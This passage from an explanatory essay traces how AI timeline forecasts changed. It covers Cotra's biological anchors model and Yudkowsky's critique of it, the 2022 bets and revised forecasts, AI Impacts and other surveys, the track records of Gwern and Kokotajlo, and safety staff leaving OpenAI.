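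Critics also complained that a trillion sounds impressive but has no clear connection to what an AI could do. Kokotajlo answered by extending the performance trends that researchers had already measured. This makes his argument depend on the scaling laws as much as Cotra's does, and those trends could level off well before 10³⁵. His thought experiment identified the number that people needed to argue about, but it did not settle the date.

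### Yudkowsky's critique and Platt's law

Yudkowsky (2021) rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*, published that December and written as a series of imaginary conversations. The first is with Hans Moravec, a roboticist who in 1988 predicted strong AI by about 2010. Moravec had estimated from the retina that the brain performs 10¹³ operations per second, then worked out when supercomputers would match it. His hardware forecast was very accurate, as supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but strong AI did not follow.

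Yudkowsky argued that the date depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Moravec could graph only the first, and ignorance of either of the others is enough to ruin the prediction. As a joke, Yudkowsky imagined that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if this were exactly true, nobody could work out the date of the disaster without knowing today's minimum.

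Yudkowsky thought the missing number could not be worked out from the brain, because engineers and evolution build things so differently. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so brains must do an enormous number of things in parallel, while chips can perform billions of steps a second, one after another. He was confident that people who understood intelligence well enough could match a human mind with less computation than the brain uses. People who understood it poorly might need far more.

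He also thought the date looked suspicious. "Platt's law", named after the writer Charles Platt, is the remark that forecasts of advanced AI tend to put it about 30 years away. Cotra published in 2020, and her median was 2050. In the dialogue, an imaginary Open Philanthropy employee replies that this is a coincidence, and that the same method would have pointed to around 2050 even if someone had used it years earlier. Yudkowsky answers that two years before the end of the world, somebody will publish another biological estimate putting AGI 30 years away.

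Platt's law is a reason to scrutinise a forecast, but it is a loose generalisation. Moravec's date was 22 years away, and in 2022 Cotra moved her median earlier, to 2040, which was then 18 years away. Agreement between forecasts is also fairly weak evidence in the report's favour. Alexander noticed that four of Cotra's six hypotheses gave dates within twenty years of 2050, and that the median on the forecasting site Metaculus was also 2052, but the Metaculus forecasters could have read Cotra's report.

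In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but defended the method as a useful way to set limits on the date. He argued that training one enormous model is a brute-force way to build transformative AI. If it would work by a certain date, a cleverer method could only bring that date forward, so nobody needs to predict the cleverer method.

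Yudkowsky had anticipated this, arguing that a limit is only useful if the brute-force method would work with the stated amount of computation, and that earlier forecasters had been wrong about that. He pointed out that the new proposal would need about ten trillion times as much computation as the single brain those forecasters had used as their anchor. Separately from this argument, he expected AI sooner than Cotra did, as did Kokotajlo, but only Kokotajlo thought that better inputs could fix the model.

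Later data support Kokotajlo on that point. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander reports that Cotra's forecasts of spending and hardware prices were close, but that she badly underestimated algorithmic progress. She expected efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, but Epoch AI estimates that it tripled each year. Her main evidence was a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to two to three years because she expected slower progress on harder problems. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

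In the medium-horizon calculation above, replacing that one input with a tripling every year moves the date from 2044 to 2032. John Crox made a similar correction to a later version of Cotra's model and got AGI in 2030. Extrapolating computation has worked for six years without the change of paradigm Yudkowsky expected, which counts against his claim that the method gives no information about dates. The 2030 date could still be wrong, because Alexander's main check on it is that it fits what other forecasters now believe, and the amount of computation that transformative AI needs is still unknown.

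## 2022 and 2023: the first broad shortening, in forecasts and surveys

When Cotra, Kokotajlo and Yudkowsky argued about the biological anchors model, they disagreed mostly about how much computation transformative AI would need. In 2022, new AI systems gave people more direct evidence. Many members of the AI safety community shortened their timelines between April and August of that year, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Surveys show that machine-learning researchers in general had shortened theirs similarly by October 2023.

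### April and May 2022

On 1 April, Yudkowsky published a post announcing that MIRI's new strategy was "Death With Dignity". The title was an April Fools' joke, but his pessimism was serious. He thought humanity would almost certainly fail to make advanced AI safe. He proposed that people working on the problem judge their efforts by how much they raised the log odds of survival, so that work could be worthwhile even if it would very probably fail. The odds are the chance of survival divided by the chance of extinction, and on a logarithmic scale every doubling of the odds counts the same. Raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% therefore counts for about as much as raising it from 10% to 18%.

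Yudkowsky's post was about the chance of survival, and someone who expected AGI in 2060 could have agreed with it. Readers still reacted strongly. One wrote that the post had helped convince them to work on AI safety. Others found it demoralising. One of them, in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, doubted that thinking about dying was a good way to improve the odds.

A few days later Google announced PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, about three times as many as GPT-3. *PaLM*, a LessWrong wiki entry by Yitz (2022), recorded Google's claim that the model's abilities jumped discontinuously as it grew. The scaling laws describe a smooth fall in loss. If an ability can appear suddenly during that fall, the laws are little help in predicting what the next model will be able to do.

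Within a week of PaLM's announcement, a LessWrong user wrote that the latest papers made it "very possible (>30%)" that AI would reach extremely dangerous levels of capability in three to seven years. The user called on the leaders of effective altruism to "pull the short-timelines fire alarm". Commenters asked what the leaders should do after that. One feared that a successful alarm would mostly produce hasty and badly aimed government bans. The user soon withdrew the call for an alarm but stood by the probability.

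Some readers had been shortening their timelines for years. One machine-learning researcher recalled in the comments that about 15 years earlier they had put AGI 60 to 90 years away. After AlphaGo they cut this to 40 to 60 years, and after GPT-2 to 15 to 30. By April 2022 they put an 80% probability on AGI arriving within 2 to 15 years. Metaculus's forecast date for AGI had also moved six years earlier, according to *Proto-AGI/First Generation AGI News and Discussions*, a thread on a futurist forum.

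Two sceptics answered the alarm post with money. Barnett and Besiroglu (2022), in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, listed seven events and offered to bet up to $1,000, at even odds, that no more than one of them would happen by the start of 2026:

- AI scores over 80% on every task in MMLU.
- AI scores over 90% on MATH without a calculator.
- AI solves over 80% of the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, at the first attempt.
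- AI wins a gold medal under the rules of the IMO Grand Challenge, a contest based on the International Mathematical Olympiad.
- A company uses more than 10³⁰ FLOP, or $1 billion of rented hardware, to train one model.
- A robot washes dishes and puts them away without breaking any, at about human speed.
- Tesla's self-driving system makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

They also offered a bet on the same events with a 2030 deadline, in which they would win $3,000 or lose $1,000. Anyone accepting it would need to be more than 75% confident that two of the events would happen by then. Critics pointed out that the alarm post had claimed only a 30% chance of dangerous AI, so its author could decline the bet without contradiction. Another reader noted that money is worth little to somebody who expects the world to end before they can spend it. The standard solution to this second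 problem is for the sceptic to pay first and collect a larger sum later if the world survives. The alarm post's author accepted the 2026 bet at even odds.

On 12 May, DeepMind released Gato, which it described in *A Generalist Agent* (2022). One network, using the same weights for every task, could play Atari games, caption images, chat, and stack blocks with a real robot arm. It produced text, button presses or joint movements depending on the context.

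Whether Gato was a step towards AGI depended on what readers thought AI still lacked. It gave those who doubted that one network could handle such different tasks a reason to shorten their timelines, but those who already expected this learned much less, because Gato was not especially good at the tasks. In a discussion of *Gato as the Dawn of Early AGI* (2022), a machine-learning practitioner complained that DeepMind had found a more roundabout way to do things that people could already do equally well. He had immediately put several earlier results to use, such as the image-and-text model CLIP. He argued that by 2022 anything worth doing improved with scale, so the important question was whether a generalist system would ever beat the specialised ones.

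### Cotra's revision

In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, published in August, Cotra moved her median for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. The rest of her distribution moved as well.

| Chance that transformative AI has arrived | Cotra's date in 2020 | Cotra's date in August 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 2032 | about 2026 |
| 15% | 2036 | 2030 |
| 50% | about 2050 | about 2040 |
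| 60% | about 2064 | about 2050 |

Cotra's probability that transformative AI would arrive by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%, tripling the odds from 0.18 to 0.54. She was therefore claiming that what she had learned since 2020, including from thinking harder, was three times as likely if it would arrive by then as if it would not.

Her most important reason was that she now thought it would be enough for AI to automate most of the work of AI research. In 2020 she had imagined a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. In her simplified example, people need ten more years to build an AI scientist, but only one if they first build an AI that makes their own field progress ten times as fast.

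The lower bar also reduced her estimate of the training required. A scientist has to master unfamiliar skills efficiently, and Cotra had expected that teaching a model to do this would take very long feedback loops, because the model would have to try to learn something difficult from scratch in each training example. But an AI researcher can do a lot by writing and running code. Companies have plenty of code to train on, and running a program is a quick way to check whether it works. Cotra also gave explicit weight to the possibility that scaling up language models to roughly the size of a brain would be enough. These models get feedback about once per subjective second, while her old short-horizon hypothesis assumed an average of about once every 32 subjective seconds.

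Her other large correction was to the price of computing. She concluded that a dollar had bought nearly ten times as much computation in 2020 as she had assumed.

The 2020 model's arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much these changes matter. Moving from the medium-horizon requirement (3 × 10³⁴ FLOP) to the short-horizon one (10³²) divides the required computation by 300, or a little over eight halvings. At 1.3 doublings a year, that brings the date forward by about six years. The tenfold correction to prices brings it forward by another two and a half, so together they would move the medium-horizon date from 2044 to about 2035. Cotra's overall median moved by a similar amount, ten years, although she expected her new numbers to keep changing.

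Cotra credited discussions with Carl Shulman, Paul Christiano, Kokotajlo and others for much of her rethinking about the bar and the training, and neither change depended on a new AI system. Recent results played a smaller part. Scaling had continued to work, as her model had assumed with 80% confidence, and AI had done better on some benchmarks than forecasters expected. She also expected profitable AI to attract more investment in research and to automate some of that research, two effects her 2020 trend lines had left out.

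Part of the ten-year shift therefore comes from changing which event counts as transformative. Whether this matters depends on how quickly automated AI research would lead to everything else. One reader objected that computing power often limits AI researchers, even in fairly small experiments. If so, replacing the researchers with AI would speed up the field much less than tenfold, and the old and new milestones could be several years apart.

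Some evidence pointed towards later dates. In March 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla paper found that developers should increase training data in proportion to a model's size. Cotra had assumed that the data needed grew only as the size to the power of 0.8. For a brain-sized model 1,700 times as large as GPT-3, the new rule requires about four times as much data as the old one, if both start from the same amount at GPT-3's size. A commenter on *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* found it odd that a more efficient way to train models should delay AGI, since developers could still use the old way. The delay appears only because Cotra fixed the model's size by comparing it with the brain. In a forecast based on how much compute developers need to reach a given level of performance, the same discovery is a reason for an earlier date.

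Cotra was also surprised that companies had not made more commercial use of language models. She took this as a sign that the models were less impressive than they seemed, or that turning their abilities into economic value was harder than she had thought. A reader suggested instead that large technology companies were holding their models back for fear of a scandal.

Other readers questioned why her forecast implied a chance of almost 4% a year between 2036 and 2040 but only 1% a year in the 2040s. Cotra replied that spending on AI was growing quickly because it had started from a low level, and that it would have to slow down once a single model cost tens of billions of dollars. One reader agreed that spending would slow eventually, but thought such a sharp drop in the yearly chance made sense only if Cotra was fairly sure the slowdown would come around 2040. If she was less sure of the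 date, the reader argued, the drop should be more gradual.

Cotra listed possible biases in both directions. She had an incentive to change her mind slowly, because a big revision would make her earlier view look unreasonable. But most of her friends already believed in short timelines, and for two years she had heard constant criticism that her dates were too late. She had heard very little criticism that they were too early, although most economists and machine-learning researchers would probably have thought so.

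### ChatGPT and GPT-4

Short timelines became easier to find on the forums that autumn. *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon* based its argument on the success of one design, the transformer. GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3 had essentially the same architecture at different sizes, and transformers were also used in Chinchilla, Gato, several image generators and Minerva, a version of PaLM for solving mathematics problems. The writer thought that AI might need no other breakthroughs.

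On 4 November, Barnett announced that he would probably lose his bet. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, and more than a million people signed up within five days. The chatbot was based on an improved version of GPT-3, so it was weaker evidence about the limits of AI than its popularity suggested. But it showed that the public wanted to use language models, which was good evidence on the question that had puzzled Cotra in August.

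OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and reported an average score of 86% on MMLU, where random guessing gets 25%. Barnett conceded two days later, and Besiroglu on 23 December, two years before their deadline. By then Barnett had written a retrospective calling it a bad bet even for someone with medium or long timelines. The trend on MMLU had already pointed to scores above 90% within a few years.

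The concessions are good evidence that two informed sceptics had underestimated progress on benchmarks, but weaker evidence about AGI. Soon after offering the bet, Barnett had argued that there was a huge gap between doing well on a handful of tests and reshaping the economy, and the bet could be won without AI closing that gap. None of this explains why he first changed his mind when he did, almost four weeks before ChatGPT was released.

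### The surveys and forecasting platforms

AI Impacts has surveyed machine-learning researchers about high-level machine intelligence several times. It ran the first survey in 2016 and reported it in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* (2017). It invited researchers who had published at two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and paid them to take part. The later surveys used the same definition of high-level machine intelligence, so this is the most useful series for tracking opinion outside the safety community.

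Two other surveys came before the 2022 shift. Müller and Bostrom ran one in 2012 and 2013 and describe it in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025). Zhang and colleagues report on another, from late 2019, in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022).

The most recent estimates come from people who forecast regularly. Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, and its two AGI questions have attracted many people. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting methods, runs a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey of this panel conducted between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

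| Series and date | Who answered | Milestone | Year of even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 people, including 72 from an AGI conference | AI does most professions at least as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 authors from NeurIPS and ICML | High-level machine intelligence | 2061 |
| Zhang and colleagues, late 2019 | Machine-learning researchers | AI does every or almost every task that people do | 2060 |
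| AI Impacts, summer 2022 | 738 authors from NeurIPS and ICML | High-level machine intelligence | 2060 |
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | 2,778 authors from leading AI venues, of whom 1,714 got this question | High-level machine intelligence | 2047 |
| MIRI, autumn 2023 | Most of MIRI's researchers | AGI | 2032 |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | AI researchers | – | Not yet published in July 2025 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | Expert panel | AI beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
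| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | Superforecasters | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | About 1,800 forecasters | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | About 1,900 forecasters | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |

AI Impacts has also surveyed researchers since 2023. In *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024*, AlexChalk (2025) asked for newer surveys. Grace replied in July 2025 that the results of the 2024 survey should be out soon.

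In the AI Impacts series, the date moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were both released between the summer 2022 survey and the October 2023 survey. The survey cannot prove that these systems caused the change, but it is hard to think of another event in those months that would have reached so many researchers. Grace and colleagues found an even larger shift on the other main question, the date of full automation of labour, which moved from 2164 to 2116.

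The 2023 respondents also gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027. Citing only the median of 2047 could suggest that machine-learning researchers had ruled out an early date.

### What limits comparison

These dates differ partly because they refer to different milestones. Müller and Bostrom asked when machines could do most professions at least as well as a typical worker, while AI Impacts asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The first milestone is easier and should come sooner, so the move from 2040 to 2061 between the surveys is not evidence that experts became more pessimistic about progress.

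For one of Metaculus's two questions, a system counts as weakly general if it passes a text-based Turing test, does well on a few exams and learns one old video game. The other question requires a harder Turing test and a robot that can assemble a model car. Both dates are much earlier than the 2052 date that Alexander quoted from Metaculus in 2022.

The Forecasting Research Institute's dates assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Its median expert gave this an 80% chance and, assuming it happens, a median date of 2050. Someone with exactly these views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40%, half of 80%, and would reach 50% only at some later date.

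Asking people what a panel will eventually conclude has already caused confusion. A panellist might think that AI will progress rapidly and still doubt that colleagues will agree it has. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which announced the panel, misreported a question of this type. A forum user called titotal showed the error, and the institute corrected both the announcement and the underlying report.

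The published year also depends on how organisers combine the answers. AI Impacts asks each person for several points on their distribution, fits a curve through them, averages the curves, and publishes the year when the average reaches 50%. Suppose one respondent is certain that AGI will arrive in 2030, another is certain of 2040, and a third is certain that it will never arrive. The average rises to 33% in 2030 and 67% in 2040, so the published year is 2040. If the second respondent is instead only 40% sure of 2040 and otherwise expects 2100, the average does not reach 50% until 2100, although two of the three respondents still expect AGI this century.

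The response rate to the AI Impacts surveys was 21% in 2016, 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023. Grace and colleagues checked for bias in who took part and found that most groups responded at similar rates. They could only compare some characteristics, though, and people who think a lot about AGI may still have been more willing to respond. The payments probably reduced this bias by giving people who weren't interested in the subject a reason to take part.

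Self-selection was a bigger problem in the survey by Müller and Bostrom. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher who ran his own survey, pointed out in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) that only 29 of their 170 respondents came from a list of the 100 most cited AI authors. The largest group, 72 people, had attended a conference on AGI and was also the keenest to respond. People who go to such conferences have usually already decided that AGI is worth working on.

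A change in who answers a survey can also look like a change of opinion. To address this, Zhang and colleagues resurveyed in 2019 some of the people who had answered in 2016. Their combined forecast moved from 2062 to 2076, although the group was small and the difference was not statistically significant. These results don't show machine-learning researchers shortening their timelines in the years when MIRI's staff were shortening theirs.

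Both communities had shortened their timelines by autumn 2023, but they were still far apart. The median among MIRI's researchers was 2032, 15 years earlier than the date AI Impacts got from machine-learning researchers around then. Some of that gap exists because MIRI's date was for AI that can do most cognitive work, which could arrive before AI that can do every task more cheaply than a person, the milestone AI Impacts used. MIRI also employs people who already worry about advanced AI, and it is only one organisation.

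## Early forecasters of language models and the trust they earned

Unlike AI Impacts, which counts every survey answer equally, readers of AI safety forums trusted some forecasters far more than others, often because those forecasters seemed to have anticipated language models. Two essays did much to create that impression, one by Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on technology, and one by Daniel Kokotajlo.

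### Gwern and the scaling hypothesis

In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), Gwern argued that GPT-3 supported the idea that once developers have a design that works at any size, they can make it more intelligent simply by training larger versions on more data. Most AI researchers still dismissed this idea. If it was right, abilities such as learning a new task from a few examples would appear without anyone building them in.

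Gwern had not expected GPT-3 to work so well. He had thought the gains from scale were already tailing off and that models beyond 100 billion parameters might be hard to justify. His essay was therefore a quick and public change of mind, followed by a forecast that the trend would continue. He used OpenAI's formula for GPT-3's loss:

Loss = 2.57 × C^−0.048

C is the training computation in petaflop/s-days, each of which is about 10²⁰ FLOP. OpenAI used 3,640 of them for GPT-3, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.73. A thousand times as much computation would reduce the loss to 1.24. Gwern wrote that he didn't know what a model with that loss could do, and that nobody else seemed to know either.

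He predicted companies' behavior less well. He thought GPT-3 was unlikely to start an arms race, because Google Brain and DeepMind did not share OpenAI's belief in scaling. In 2025 he added a note to the essay acknowledging that something like an arms race had happened.

In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, written in May 2022, Gwern expected AI to master video and music, and suggested that mathematics might bring a surprise. He also thought the largest companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models, but six months later ChatGPT set off a rush to do so. Gwern calls this his most important wrong prediction, though he doesn't blame himself for it because OpenAI's own staff hadn't foreseen how popular ChatGPT would be.

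### "What 2026 Looks Like"

Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like" in August 2021, about 16 months before ChatGPT. He described a plausible 2022, then asked what would follow from it in 2023, and continued this way to 2026. He gave no probabilities for individual events and did not expect all of them to happen.

*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) grades 35 of the forecast's claims about 2022 through 2024. Seven of nine claims were right for 2022, five of ten for 2023, and seven of 16 for 2024. In total, 19 were right, nine were partly right or ambiguous, and seven were wrong. (The published totals contain an addition error.) The grader also rated how hard each claim had been to predict, and rated every wrong claim as at least "speculative but on trend".

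One person graded the essay in about an hour, mostly by intuition, and changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's colleague. Kokotajlo went through the essay again with an interviewer in Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. The table combines these two assessments with the list of errors Scott Alexander gives in *Introducing AI 2027*.

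| Forecast in 2021 | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| In 2023, revenue repays training costs within about a year | OpenAI's revenue reached about $2 billion a year, and training a top model cost $100 million or more | Right |
| In 2024, the largest training run uses about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | xAI used about 3 × 10²⁵ for Grok-2 | Right |
| In 2024, nobody trains a substantially bigger model | Companies put more effort into efficiency but trained some bigger models | Disputed |
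| In 2024, excitement about chatbots fades | The grader thought it had not, but a reader thought it had | Disputed |
| In mid-2024, the US restricts chip exports to China | It did so in late 2022 | Right event, wrong date |
| In 2025, AI beats people at the negotiation game Diplomacy | Meta's Cicero did so in late 2022 | Right event, wrong date |
| In 2024, new factories ease the chip shortage | The shortage got worse, and no new factory could make the most advanced chips | Wrong |
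| From 2024, AI propaganda helps split the internet into political camps | Neither happened to anything like the extent he described | Mostly wrong |
| In 2025, developers get better results by running models for longer, in "bureaucracies" | They built agents that call on other agents and check their work | Right |
| By 2026, companies have trained AI assistants partly on video games | The assistants arrived, but companies trained them on mathematics, coding and web research | Right result, wrong route |

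The grader thought that Kokotajlo had done better on technical questions than on questions about society, and had slightly underestimated what AI would be able to do. His clearest mistake in the other direction was expecting chip factories too soon. This matters for timelines because a forecast that assumes ever more computation also depends on chip production.

Alexander was more enthusiastic. He wrote of Kokotajlo, "He got it all right", but immediately listed three errors, on export restrictions, Diplomacy and propaganda. Two of the errors concerned events that came sooner than Kokotajlo expected, which makes him look cautious. Alexander did not mention the chip factories. He was helping with *AI 2027* at the time and used Kokotajlo's record to introduce it.

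Alexander presented the new scenario as the sequel that Kokotajlo had promised in 2021. He introduced Lifland as the top-ranked forecaster in an initiative run by the research institute RAND, and said that the investment firm of Jonas Vollmer, another team member, had backed Anthropic early. These details gave readers a reason to trust the team even if they could not judge the scenario's technical arguments. But Alexander warned that the team did not expect to be as lucky again.

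### Forecasts that were too slow

Kokotajlo's record looked better because many careful people had done worse. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best score AI would achieve on the MATH benchmark. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts about AI and other dangers. Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected smoother progress than Yudkowsky, compared the odds they gave AI of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

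| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH in June 2022 | Steinhardt's forecasters: about 13%, with more than 20% extremely unlikely | 50% |
| Chance of AI reaching Olympiad gold by 2025 | Superforecasters: 2.3%. Subject experts: 8.6% | AI reached gold standard in July 2025 |
| The same | Christiano: under 8%. Yudkowsky: over 16% | The same |

Steinhardt's own prediction for MATH had been even lower than his forecasters'. Some bolder forecasts were more accurate. *Grading my 2022 predictions for 2025* (2025) reviews its writer's forecast that AI would match human experts on MATH in 2023. The best score that year was 84.3%, not far below the 90% an Olympiad gold medallist scored.

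Yudkowsky beat Christiano on the Olympiad question, but the result is weaker evidence than it sounds. He gave at least twice the probability to what happened, so someone who had trusted the two men's views equally should now favour his by about two to one. But he had not predicted the gold medal. He gave it a probability of "over 16%", so he may still have thought it unlikely.

### How much one success proves

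A reader who hears about a forecaster because a prediction came true also has to consider the unmentioned forecasters who were wrong. Suppose 1,000 people each publish a bold forecast about AI. Five are skilled, and each has a 60% chance of being right. The other 995 can be right only by luck, and each has a 1% chance.

On average, three skilled forecasters and about ten lucky ones succeed, so the chance that a successful forecaster is skilled is 3 ÷ 12.95, or about 23%. Skill made success sixty times as likely, but most successful forecasters were still unskilled because unskilled people were so much more common.

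*2025 in AI predictions* includes some of the forecasts that people usually forget. One person predicted that AI would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, by the end of 2025. The highest score was 37.2%, according to the collection. If AI had reached 75%, that person might now have a following.

Several things can make a success more convincing:

- **Specific claims.** If the forecast is so detailed that only one unskilled person in 1,000 would get it right, and skilled people still succeed 60% of the time, the 23% rises to 75%.
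- **Scoring rules fixed in advance.** If people decide afterwards what counts as a success, and their generosity lets 5% of the unskilled through, it falls to about 6%.
- **Repeated success.** If the same person succeeds twice, and the two forecasts are independent, it rises to about 95%.

Kokotajlo does well on specific claims, since few people in 2021 published anything so detailed. However, nobody fixed the scoring rules beforehand, and the 35 claims graded together are far from independent, so they are much weaker evidence than 35 separate tests would be. Someone who correctly guessed that language models would keep improving with scale would have been right about larger training runs, higher revenue and better assistants for much the same reason.

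### Garfinkel on deferring to Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky had a reputation for foresight too, because he had warned about advanced AI long before most people took it seriously. After he published "Death With Dignity" in April 2022, Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, worried that the post had frightened people more because of who wrote it than because of its arguments. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Garfinkel argued that people should not defer to Yudkowsky more than to anyone else who was smart and had thought about AI risk for a long time.

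He listed several of Yudkowsky's predictions that he considered dramatic and overconfident. In 1999, Yudkowsky, then about 20, guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and expected it to destroy humanity by default. In 2001, he thought his own small team would build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers in a basement finding the key insights and needing little computing power. Hanson put more emphasis on computation and data, which fits later progress better, although he also praised a project that turned out to be a dead end.

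Garfinkel acknowledged that he had cherry-picked these examples and that a complete survey would make Yudkowsky look better. His list therefore has the opposite selection bias from a list of successful forecasters. He thought a one-sided list was fair because Yudkowsky often drew attention to his own successes.

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo objected that anyone who makes big claims about a new subject will get some of them wrong, and that people without embarrassing misses have mostly avoided making bold ones. He thought readers should correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence but still give his general view more weight than almost anyone else's. Garfinkel replied that having original ideas and giving accurate probabilities are different skills, so a person can be the first to notice a danger and still be a poor judge of how likely it is.

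Ngo doubted that the exact probabilities affected many decisions. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, disagreed. He had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put the chance of AI killing everyone at 99.99%. Someone who believed that would think preventing a deadly pandemic mattered in only one future out of 10,000, because AI would kill everyone in the rest. At 50%, it would matter in half of them. Another participant guessed that Yudkowsky's figure was about 95%, but even then it would matter in only one out of 20. Ngo answered that Shah was taking one number from Yudkowsky and ignoring the rest of his outlook, including his view that extra money for AI safety would achieve little.

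Garfinkel later conceded that he had not done enough to show how much weight Yudkowsky deserved. But he maintained that being early is not proof of good judgement, since people can be early because they are too confident. That point is persuasive. The item on Garfinkel's list most relevant to timelines is the 2001 prediction, in which Yudkowsky gave a short timeline for AI that proved wrong. One old mistake is weak evidence about his later arguments, but an assessment of his forecasting record should include it along with the Olympiad forecast.

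### From language models to dates for AGI

Skill in one kind of forecasting does not always carry over to another. Superforecasters, who had earned their title mostly on politics and economics, underestimated AI when they gave it a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. People who predicted language models well might be just as wrong about AGI.

Collier asked Kokotajlo how much his record should count in favour of *AI 2027*, and he answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either". The new scenario covered fewer years than his 2021 one but involved more technological change. For the earlier scenario, he had to foresee how programs that predict text would become chatbots, then learn to reason in writing, then act as agents. *AI 2027* adds large teams of agents, models that keep learning as they work, completely new designs, and AI that accelerates its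 own development.

His method also works best for the near future. He says he looked at existing technology and asked what the obvious next step would be. He predicted the size of models by extending trends he had found in Cotra's work, and he thinks he was partly lucky to get the exact years right. Predicting a date for AGI requires many more steps, some of which depend on inventions nobody has made yet. It also requires knowing how capable an AI has to be, and Gwern admitted he lacked this kind of knowledge when he could predict GPT-4's loss but not its abilities.

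The newer scenario, AI 2027, did less well in an early test. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on the quantities the scenario forecast for 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. Kokotajlo's record is a good reason to listen to him about what AI will do in the next year or two, but a weaker reason to adopt his date for AGI.

Which early forecasters were right depends on which of their forecasts one counts. Gwern praised Hans Moravec for predicting in 1998 that computing power to rival a human would become affordable in the 2020s, while Yudkowsky cited Moravec's failed forecast for 2010 as a warning. Kokotajlo credits Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who expected AGI in the late 2020s, although that forecast has not come true yet. He also says that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and a few other people he knows at OpenAI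 and Anthropic were too optimistic about having AGI by now.

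## 2023 to early 2025: signals from people inside the AI companies

Between 2023 and early 2025, several people who worked at the leading AI companies said publicly that AGI, or something beyond it, might be only a few years away. They saw new models before release, unlike most of the machine-learning researchers who had shortened their timelines by autumn 2023.

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. The company wrote in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that superintelligence "seems far off now" but "could arrive this decade". It gave no probability and said in a footnote that it was very uncertain how fast the technology would develop.

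Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. OpenAI promised them 20% of the computing power it had secured so far and aimed to solve the problem within four years. They planned to build an AI that could do safety research about as well as a person, then run it at a very large scale. The plan could meet its deadline only if AI was able to do this research before July 2027, so it implied a second forecast.

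### The departures from OpenAI

Members of OpenAI's safety staff began to leave in early 2024. William Saunders, who worked on superalignment, resigned in February. In April, Kokotajlo left and OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, another member of the superalignment team. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May (Fortune, 2024). In August, Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety remained at OpenAI.

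Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He also complained that OpenAI had broken its public promise of computing power, the blogger Zvi recounted in *OpenAI*. If Leike was right, the 20% commitment is weaker evidence of what OpenAI's leaders believed than it seemed in 2023.

Kokotajlo said he resigned from OpenAI because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly "around the time of AGI". Readers could infer that he thought AGI was close, since someone who expected it in 2070 would be unlikely to resign over that concern. He had already thought so in 2021, before he joined, so his resignation was better evidence about OpenAI's management than about its models.

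Departing staff could not say everything they knew. Piper (2024) revealed in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* that OpenAI's exit agreement forbade former employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives or acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose equity they had already earned. When people asked Saunders why he had resigned, he answered "no comment". Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he stood to lose about $2 million, according to TIME. He later joined current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind in calling for a "right to warn" the public.

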